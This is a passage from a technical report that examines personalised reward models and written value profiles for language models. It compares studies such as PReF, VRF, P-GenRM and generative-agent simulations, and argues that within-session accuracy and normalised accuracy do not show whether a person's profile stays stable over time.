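Three numbers can't reproduce all eight of Ana's weights exactly. They give brevity and frankness the same weight, 0.67, while her true weights are 0.8 and 0.5. But the overall error is small because her tastes nearly follow the usual pattern. The exact three-number profile would favour the same answer as her true weights on 93% of random pairs, according to the angle formula used for the kidney studies. If the profile were estimated from 15 comparisons, that figure would be about 81%. A profile with eight separate weights would reach only 79% after 30 comparisons, and would not do better than the three-number profile until about 250 comparisons.

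### Users who don't fit the shared dimensions

Ben, an invented user, has the same weights as Ana except that his weight on caution is +0.7 instead of −0.7. He wants short, frank answers that mention the risks. His weight on plainness is (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.7)/√3 = 0.35, which implies a weight of −0.2 on caution, so the system would favour answers with fewer of the warnings he wants. More comparisons would not help, because no setting of the three weights describes someone who likes both brevity and caution. Even with unlimited data, the profile would favour the same answer as Ben's true weights on only 70% of pairs, a lower share than a profile with eight separate weights would reach after 30 comparisons.

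A retest would not reveal the problem either, because with enough comparisons Ben's three weights would come out the same every time. His profile would be highly reliable and still wrong about caution. Using fewer dimensions makes profiles more repeatable partly by removing what is peculiar to each person. The developer could add a fourth base function if enough earlier users shared Ben's combination of tastes, but would never add one for a quirk that only one person has.

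This limitation tends not to show up in simulations with made-up users. In PReF's first dataset, Attributes, every simulated user has two traits, such as a preference for concise and humorous answers, drawn from seven qualities that can each go in either direction. This gives 84 possible users. Eight base functions are enough to represent all seven qualities, so every user fits within the shared dimensions. For PRISM, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions, but this reflects the differences between people that GPT-4o simulates. Real people may differ in more ways, and GPT-4o was poor at predicting individual participants' favourites in *PRISM-X*.

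### How PReF performed

With fewer than ten comparisons from each simulated user, PReF achieved an AUC 10% to 15% higher than a model that scores answers the same way for everyone. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. A separate model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The researchers added no deliberate noise to the simulated choices. They had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, which removed one of the few possible sources of inconsistency in a simulated user's choices.

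Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each made 30 choices in a web app. The first 15 determined the person's weights on base functions learned from the simulated users. Each of the last 15 was between an answer from GPT-4o and a revision chosen to suit the person's weights. The volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% interval, 57% to 77%).

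This interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which suggests that the benefit varied considerably between people. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions may have included nothing the indifferent group cared about. These volunteers could be examples of Ben's problem, but they could also have answered erratically, or 15 comparisons may have given them the wrong weights. The data can't distinguish these explanations because no prompt appeared twice.

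The 67% win rate also doesn't measure how much the individual weights contributed. If most people liked the revisions because they were livelier than GPT-4o's default answers, a single style for everyone might have won nearly as often. A simple control would have been to show each volunteer some revisions chosen with another volunteer's weights. If those had won 60% of the time, only seven of the 17 points above an even split would be due to personalisation.

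### Learned features, prototypes and starting points

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, developed almost the same model independently. They studied how well it generalises to new people. Their error bound depends mainly on the quantity

(W/n + B) / m

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons per rater, W is the average variance of the prediction error within a rater and B is its variance between raters. With a fixed number of raters, the error never disappears, however many comparisons each one makes. A fixed budget goes furthest if every comparison comes from a different rater. If W and B are equal, for example, 1,000 comparisons from 50 people leave about ten times as much variance as 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people. This is sensible advice for learning base functions, but a dataset collected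 this way can't show whether anyone is consistent.

To test the model, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who either like or dislike each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. These users always chose the answer with the higher total across the properties, without noise. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. Refitting only the last layer of a model trained without user identities did not help either, so the features have to be learned from data that record who made each choice.

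Without noise, these users are easier to learn from than people. Each choice shows for certain which side of a line the user's weights lie on, and doubling the number of comparisons roughly halves the error in the fitted direction. With noise, halving the error takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A perfect profile would also predict every choice a noiseless user makes, but only about 72% of Ana's.

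PAL, a method that Shenfeld and colleagues compared with PReF, places each user at an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from it. This point is a mixture of a few prototypes shared by all users. With K prototypes, a new user has only K − 1 unknown proportions, so the number of comparisons needed should depend on K, not on how many features describe an answer. But a mixture always lies between the prototypes, so PAL can't represent a user who is more extreme than all of them.

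Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), also uses a weighted sum of base functions, but it learns starting weights shared by all users. During training, it adjusts these weights to a few of one user's comparisons, tests the result on other comparisons by the same user, and then changes the starting weights so that later adjustments work better. If a new user supplies only a few comparisons, the fitted weights stay close to the starting weights, much as hierarchical estimates stay close to the population average.

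Cai and colleagues also give more influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly, so that people with unusual tastes are not neglected. With real people, this could make the model fit some noise, because training error is high both for users who want something unusual and for users who answer erratically.

Few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) applies the same learning method to the chatbot itself, so a few of a user's choices directly change its answers. It needs no separate reward model and produces no list of weights, so a developer would have to check whether a profile was stable by fitting it on two different days and comparing the chatbot's answers.

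### Attaching uncertainty to the weights

All these methods produce a single best estimate for each user, whether they have three comparisons or three hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises this and replaces the estimate with a probability distribution. Its method, VRF, makes less confident predictions when a user's preferences are unclear. On PRISM, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 68% smaller for VRF than for a model that doesn't distinguish between users.

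VRF measures only part of the uncertainty in a value profile. A neural network assigns each comparison a position μ_i and a variance σ_i², and the user's overall variance is

σ² = 1 / (1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² + … + 1/σ_n²)

This formula doesn't include the positions, so two comparisons that point in opposite directions reduce the variance just as much as two that agree, if the network gives them the same individual variances. The total also shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, even if they all come from one sitting, so it doesn't account for session variance.

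The paper also compares VRF with other methods on simulated users from a dataset called PersonalLLM. PReF correctly predicted 94% of choices for users seen in training but only 81% for new users. For new users, a model that ignores who the user is predicted 90.5% correctly, and VRF 95.1%. The model that ignores the user did well because the simulated users agree with one another on most pairs, even in the version of the dataset designed to be most diverse.

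The gaps were much smaller with the real choices of new PRISM users. The user-blind model was right 60.2% of the time, PAL 60.8% and VRF 61.6%. VRF's gain of 1.4 percentage points over the user-blind model may still be worthwhile, but it gives little reason to think the weights describe individuals accurately.

### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on the same three datasets. P-SOUPS contains six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. For TL;DR, five real annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts.

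The simulated users in both datasets are perfectly consistent. Dong and colleagues list the real annotators' consistency as unknown because the data contain no repeated judgments to measure it with.

The gap between methods reached 36% where users strongly disagreed. The best method overall trained one model with a learned code for each user, which beat training a separate model for each person by up to 6%. On the real annotators' choices, nearly all the methods performed about the same, including the model that ignored who the user was. More data per user generally improved accuracy, but two methods failed to learn the opposing tastes in P-SOUPS however much data they received.

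Dong and colleagues also tested the methods with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from new simulated users in Personal-LLM. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which learns from many users how to interpret a few examples, came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on all of a user's data. Using the model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than ignoring the user.

Sharing information helped least for the most unusual user, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The user-blind model did not capture this user's preferences. A separate model did, but the shared model with user codes, which was the best on average, captured them only partially.

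Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between two accuracies:

room = consistency of individuals − accuracy of a user-blind model

The first quantity is what this report calls the average modal share, the ceiling on accuracy. A thought experiment by Barreto and colleagues leads to the same formula. A system's best expected score is the popularity of the majority's choice if it must answer before knowing who is asking, and the average modal share if it learns the user's identity first.

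For the summaries, majority opinion matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues suppose that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, which would leave three to nine points for personalisation to gain. But they base this figure on the customary range for Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, not how often people repeat a choice. Without a retest, we can't tell whether the methods performed alike because the annotators had similar tastes or chose inconsistently, or because the methods missed real differences.

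### The cost in safety and reasoning

Personalisation also damaged other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that scored well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on one simulated user's choices at a time. It became better at predicting those users' choices but up to 20% worse on safety and reasoning tests. On the TL;DR data, where there was little to personalise, neither score changed much.

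These losses came from retraining a whole model, so they may not carry over to PReF, which adjusts only a few weights and so limits what a user's choices can change. Barreto and colleagues also suggest adding hand-written features for agreed goals such as safety. A developer could then hold the weights on those features fixed. But if one of the adjustable dimensions includes caution, as plainness does for Ana, a few accidental clicks could make the system choose less cautious answers. With 15 comparisons and three dimensions, the standard error of each weight is about 0.6, large enough that a user who is neutral about plainness could end up with a fairly strong weight on it.

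### Three past choices from real users

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their method on the recorded choices of 720 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. A language model reads three of a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a list of weighted criteria for the current question, and scores the candidate answers against those criteria. The researchers first trained the model on examples written by OpenAI's o3, then rewarded it for correct predictions and for criteria that matched the user's stated wishes.

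The smaller version, with eight billion parameters, predicted 72.7% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM. A user-blind model of the same size predicted 67.2% and 63.3%. GPO, PAL and VPL (an earlier method that summarises a user's choices in a hidden code) all did worse than the user-blind model on both datasets. GPO was the best method for new simulated users in Dong and colleagues' comparison, but here it scored nine points below the user-blind model on Chatbot Arena. It had far fewer examples per user in this test, and the users were real people.

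Knowing the user explains only part of the gain over the user-blind model, because P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it scores and has had more elaborate training. In a test that helps separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the histories of eight similar users instead of the user's own, and accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The user's own three choices therefore seem to contain useful information that similar users' choices lack.

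It is less clear what that information is. Three noisy comparisons can't determine even three weights well (by the formula above, the reliability would be 0.27), but they do show the model what the user talks about and what kind of answer the user liked earlier, possibly in the same conversation. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. If each comparison added a little evidence about a stable set of weights, we would expect a steadier rise. Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern. Chance differences between the separately trained models may also have contributed.

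Scoring each answer 16 times and adding the scores from eight similar users' histories raised accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. Repeated scoring averages out randomness in the language model's judgments but not in the user's three choices, which stay the same each time.

Zhang and colleagues criticise fixed profiles because people want different things in different situations. They print two profiles of one user, one for a music request and one for a question about moral responsibility. Both give helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100, but only the second includes openness to philosophical discussion. The user's priorities may well differ between these topics, but some of the variation comes from the model that wrote the profiles, since the second profile gives values a weight of 30 at first and 5 in the final list. One could measure how much by having the model write both profiles several times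 from the same choices.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) removes human inconsistency from the test. For each question and user profile, it pairs an answer that follows the criteria in the user's rubric with one that violates them. The benchmark can show whether a reward model applies given criteria correctly, and the paper also checks whether high scores go with better personalised answers in practice. But because the rubric determines the correct choice, the benchmark can't show whether a person would make the same choice, or would make it again if asked a second time.

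The table summarises the evidence on new users and real annotators.

| Study | Whose choices | Comparisons per user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated, no added noise | Fewer than 10 | AUC 10–15% above user-blind model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | 67% preferred to GPT-4o's default |
| Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated, no noise | 10 | About 70% correct, above user-blind model |
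| Dong and colleagues | Simulated, no noise | 30–300 | Best method close to full-data accuracy |
| Dong and colleagues | 5 annotators | Thousands | Little or no gain |
| Zhang and colleagues | 131 Chatbot Arena users | 3 | 72.7% against 67.2% user-blind |
| Zhang and colleagues | 720 PRISM participants | 3 | 65.3% against 63.3% user-blind |

None of these studies asked anyone to judge the same pair again on another day.

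### Why accuracy in the same sitting doesn't show stability

Researchers usually test a personalised reward model by fitting it to some of a user's comparisons and predicting the rest. Accurate predictions show that the model has not merely memorised the answers. But when all the comparisons come from one sitting, as they did for PReF's volunteers, the test can't establish that the profile would still predict the user's choices on another day.

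A hypothetical user, Cleo, has eight weights that change completely every night. During any one day they stay fixed, and her choices are as predictable as Ana's. A profile fitted to 30 of her comparisons would predict about 67% of her other choices that day, the same as for Ana, so a test within one sitting can't distinguish the two women. The next morning, Cleo's profile would predict 50% of her choices, no better than chance, while Ana's would still predict 67%.

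Real people are surely more like Ana, but smaller changes are also hard to detect. With the session variance assumed earlier, a profile fitted to 30 comparisons would predict about 68% of choices in the same sitting and 65% on another day. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 test comparisons from each day to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and PReF's volunteers supplied 420.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of how well a profile describes someone within a single day. Between 30 and 200 comparisons, the reliability of Ana's weights rises from 0.58 to 0.90, but the share of her new choices that the profile predicts correctly rises only from 67% to 71%. Most of the wrong predictions are due to her own inconsistency, and many of the pairs she answers consistently are so one-sided that even a poor profile gets them right.

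A better test would use the same number of comparisons but divide them by date. The developer would fit the profile to some of Monday's comparisons and test it on new questions on Friday, so users couldn't repeat answers from memory. Keswani and colleagues also tested their kidney models on later sessions. Testing the profile on the rest of Monday's comparisons as well would show how much accuracy is lost by Friday. The developer should also test other users' profiles on the same choices. If they predict those choices as well as the user's own profile does, the profile has captured shared tastes.

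### When prediction may be enough

A developer could reply that users want better answers, and that a profile that helps find them doesn't need stable weights. Stability of the weights is also not well defined in PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues note that one can mix the base functions together and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any predictions. A retrained model may therefore give a user completely different weights that produce the same predictions, so any fair test of stability has to compare predictions or chosen answers.

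An unreliable profile can also be useful. Suppose a system generates many answers and gives Ana the one that scores highest under her estimated weights. If the answers' values are normally distributed, the share of the possible improvement she gets is cos θ, where θ is the angle between her estimated and true weights. After 30 comparisons this share is 0.78, although the reliability of each weight is only 0.58. With the assumed session variance, the share would be 0.81 in the same sitting and 0.67 on another day, both far better than ignoring her tastes.

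If the profile is only for the current conversation, variation in a user's choices between sessions even helps. A user in a hurry wants brief answers now, and a model that reflects this will serve them better than one fitted to their long-term average. The chatbot can keep updating the profile and give recent choices more weight.

This defence works for an assistant whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. It works less well when the system keeps the profile for months, because the user's mood in one session then affects answers long after it has passed. It does not work when the profile represents someone in their absence. A juror in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* or a food-rescue volunteer with a voting model cannot reject a bad decision before it takes effect. In those settings, a profile like Ben's, which gets most choices right but has the wrong sign on caution, would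 repeatedly vote against his views on the decisions where caution matters most.

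## Written profiles and predictions judged against a person's own retest

A value profile can also be a short text, such as "dislikes profanity but tolerates blunt disagreement". A text has no numerical weights to compare between two days, so researchers judge it by how well a model given the text predicts the person's answers. Some have also compared a model's accuracy with how well people's own later answers match their earlier ones.

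### Compressing ratings into a description

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used two language models. The encoder reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may hold. The researchers instructed it to list general beliefs and allowed it to speculate as long as the list was exhaustive. The decoder reads this list and a new question and gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the encoder without further training. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 2, as the decoder on half the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half.

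The most detailed results come from OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinions with about 73 answers per person. The researchers randomly split each person's answers between the encoder and a test set. The encoder received from 2 to about 71 answers per person, with an average of 37.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information about a person improved the decoder's predictions of that person's answers. They took the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave to each actual answer, averaged this over many answers, and recorded how far the average fell, in nats, when the decoder had information about the person. With no information, the decoder typically gave the actual answer a probability of 37%. With up to 32 of the person's earlier answers, this rose to 44%, a gain of 0.158 nats.

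| What the decoder knows about the person | Accuracy | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% | 0 |
| Up to 8 earlier answers | 60.0% | 0.117 |
| Up to 32 earlier answers | 62.3% | 0.158 |
| Written profile | 60.3% | 0.117 |
| Political ideology | 59.2% | 0.091 |
| Eleven demographic facts | 61.0% | 0.128 |
| Demographic facts and written profile | 62.4% | 0.158 |

The profile kept 74% of the information in the raw answers (0.117/0.158), and over 70% in each of the four largest datasets. But it held no more information than eight raw answers, even though the encoder had usually been given many more.

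On OpinionQA, the demographic facts predicted slightly better than the profile, mainly because they included party and ideology. Profiles were more informative in the four other datasets with demographic facts, which covered hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations, British political opinions and chatbot preferences, though the last two were small and gave noisy results. Someone's age, education and religion are therefore a poor substitute for their past ratings, except where answers follow party lines.

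### Would other ratings give the same description?

Sorensen and colleagues do not report whether two samples of one person's ratings lead to the same profile, and they leave the effect of the choice and number of ratings to future work. They also warn that several sets of values may explain the same ratings equally well, in which case the encoder's choice between them may be arbitrary. Someone who calls a crude joke about a politician harmless might care about free speech, enjoy crude jokes or dislike the politician. An encoder allowed to speculate may list any of these, and a different sample of ratings could easily lead it to list a different one.

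Another of their experiments suggests that the predictions may be more stable than the profiles' wording. The researchers picked eight descriptions from 100 randomly chosen profiles and assigned each person to the one that best fitted their ratings. On OpinionQA, these eight descriptions kept 77% of the information, slightly more than the individual profiles did. The individual details in the profiles therefore added nothing measurable, and most of the useful information was about which of a few broad groups a person belonged to. Two samples of 30 answers would often put a person in the same group. On hate speech, the eight descriptions kept much less of the information, so individual details, and any instability in them, probably matter more there.

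The researchers also checked that the decoder responds sensibly to the profile text. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions to match, and it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This shows that a profile emphasising personal liberty leads to the predictions a reader would expect, but not that the person values liberty.

A developer could test stability directly without collecting new ratings. They could split 60 of a person's ratings into two random halves, have the encoder write two profiles from each half, and compare all four profiles' predictions on new questions. Disagreement between profiles from the same half would come from randomness in the encoder, and any additional disagreement between profiles from different halves would come from the choice of ratings. If all the ratings came from one sitting, as in OpinionQA, the test would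 not measure how much results vary between sittings.

### Users of a research assistant after five months

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) includes a retest. In the study, 19 computer science researchers spent five weeks using a research assistant that writes reports from scientific papers. Before writing each report, the assistant proposed about eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies, and the user ticked the ones they wanted.

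The researchers then asked language models to predict which actions each user had ticked. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the actions a model predicted as ticked that the user really did tick. Recall is the share of the user's ticked actions that the model predicted. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study averages the F1 scores for ticked and unticked actions. Users ticked 68% of the actions in the test data, so a model that always predicts a tick would be right 68% of the time. But its F1 would be 0.81 for ticked actions and 0 for unticked ones, an average of only 0.40. Random guessing scored 0.50.

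GPT-5 scored 0.614 when it saw 1,000 past choices from all users, and 0.683 when it saw only the past choices of the user in question. It did worse with written rules than with the user's own choices. It scored 0.631 with five rules it had inferred from those choices, and 0.603 with five rules the user had written, which were therefore no more useful than the past choices from all users.

Five months after the main study, 18 of the users chose actions again for four of their earlier queries. Treating the new choices as predictions of the old ones gives an F1 of 0.672. GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same queries.

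If people tick the same share of actions on both occasions, this F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2, where kappa is the chance-corrected agreement used for the economic surveys. A score of 0.672 therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, close to the 0.36 for the chatbot users who returned after three days.

Users' consistency scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each user repeated only about 32 choices. If all 18 users were equally consistent, we would still expect their scores to range from about 0.50 to 0.84. The actual range is wider, so some users are probably more consistent than others.

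### Why equal scores do not mean equal knowledge

GPT-5 and the users' retest succeeded and failed on different choices, so the close scores of 0.664 and 0.672 don't show that GPT-5 modeled these users about as well as they knew themselves. GPT-5 did better than the retest for the less consistent users and clearly worse for some of the most consistent ones, whose choices were predictable in principle. The users' new choices matched their old ones best on general actions, while GPT-5 was better at predicting choices between actions tailored to the user's own papers.

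GPT-5 also had an easier task. It predicted choices from the original five weeks using other choices from those weeks, while the retest compared choices made five months apart. Some users' goals had changed by then. One user had originally ticked an action that would begin the report with definitions of fall detection, because it suited the report's audience. At the retest, the user left it unticked because they now planned to read the report instead of sharing it, and already knew what a fall was.

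Balepur and colleagues conclude that such changes limit how well any model can predict users' choices. But a change that happened months later could not have made the original choices harder to predict, although goals can also change from one query to the next.

Even if people did not really change between the two tests, matching the retest is a weak standard, because a good profile can predict a person better than one earlier answer does. If users ticked 68% of the actions both times, an F1 of 0.672 means that they repeated about 71% of their choices. By the formula from the first section, the accuracy ceiling is then between 71% and 83%. GPT-5 may therefore have been close to the ceiling or more than ten percentage points below it.

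### Simulated people and normalised accuracy

An earlier study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), turned the comparison with a person's retest into a formal score. An AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. A language model read each interview transcript and answered the survey as that person.

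The simulations matched 68.85% of participants' first answers. Participants themselves repeated 81.25%. Normalised accuracy divides one by the other:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

Simulations that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71.

Dividing by retest agreement is meant to avoid penalising a model for people's inconsistency, but it can make a model look better just because people are inconsistent. Suppose every question has two options, and each person gives their usual answer with probability p. A model with no information about individuals always gives the most popular answer, which matches a person's usual answer 70% of the time. If p is 0.95, the model is right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. Retest agreement is 0.905, so the normalised accuracy is 0.75. The table shows the same calculation for less consistent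 people, along with scores for a coin flip and a perfect profile.

| Modal share p | Retest agreement | Coin flip, normalised | Popular answer, normalised | Perfect profile, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.21 |

The model that gives popular answers uses the same information in every row, but its score rises from 0.75 to 1.00 as people become less consistent. In the last row, it appears to predict people as well as they predict themselves, even though it makes the same predictions for everyone.

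Subtracting the 50% that a coin flip would achieve from both numbers doesn't solve the problem. The model's scores would then be 0.44, 0.67 and 1.00. The denominator has to be the accuracy ceiling, which in this example is p:

(accuracy − 0.5) / (p − 0.5)

This gives 0.40 in all three rows. A single retest only narrows the ceiling to a range, so researchers should report this score as a range too. To measure what the model knows about individuals, they should subtract the accuracy of always predicting the most popular answer instead of 0.5, which would correctly give this model a score of zero.

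### What later work found

Park and colleagues revised their paper in 2026, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and leaving out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The revised main text reports raw accuracy alongside the retest rate, and an appendix gives the normalised figures. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers on the retest. Simulations given the interview matched 69.4% of participants' answers, and those also given the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8%. Simulations given only demographic facts matched 60.4%, and random answers matched 35.2%.

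Dividing accuracy by the retest rate gives 0.92 for the simulations with the most information, but also 0.76 for those with only demographic facts and 0.44 for random answers. The simulations with the most information closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic simulations and the retest, and those with only the interview closed 47%.

The original score for economic games was even more misleading. Participants had divided money with strangers and contributed to shared funds, and the simulations' normalised correlation with their choices was 0.66. According to the revision, this score mostly depends on predicting which games lead people to give more. Across people within a single game, the correlation between simulated and real choices was only 0.11 for the interview simulations, compared with 0.44 for participants' own retest. Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements, which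 divides by the square root of the reliability instead of the reliability itself, raises 0.11 only to 0.19.

Work on a larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, shows a similar contrast between high normalised scores and limited knowledge of individuals. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that the dataset's 2,058 participants each gave more than 500 answers over three waves, then repeated 17 tasks in a fourth wave as a retest. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulations of these people were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of the retest benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

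*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used the same participants' data to predict 164 other outcomes. The simulations had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The model was not significantly more accurate when given a person's full record than when given only demographic facts. The full record improved the correlation between simulated and real answers across people, but the correlation was still modest.

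The revised study by Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from individual information, probably because its questions were closer to what the model had read. In their interviews, participants had stated or clearly implied the answers to 41% of the survey questions. An ordinary statistical classifier that used people's other survey answers reached 72.6%, about the same as the best simulations, but it needed several hundred other participants' answers to each question it predicted.

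The researchers also ran the interview simulations twice for 200 participants. The simulations repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs. Rerunning a simulation therefore can't show how stable the person's views are.

In the revision, Park and colleagues also ran a test that the studies of personalised reward models lacked. They gave the simulations information from the first sitting and scored them against participants' answers from both sittings.

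| What the simulation knew | Accuracy, first sitting | Accuracy, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% |

Accuracy barely changed for the demographic simulations, so the later answers were not much harder to predict in general. The simulations with the most information lost two percentage points, and their advantage over the demographic ones shrank from 12.4 points to 10.4. Some of their information about each person therefore applied only to the first sitting. The loss was larger for survey answers than for interviews, perhaps because a quick choice on a rating scale depends more on mood than a two-hour account of someone's life does. Some participants may also have changed their minds within the two weeks, which would lower accuracy.
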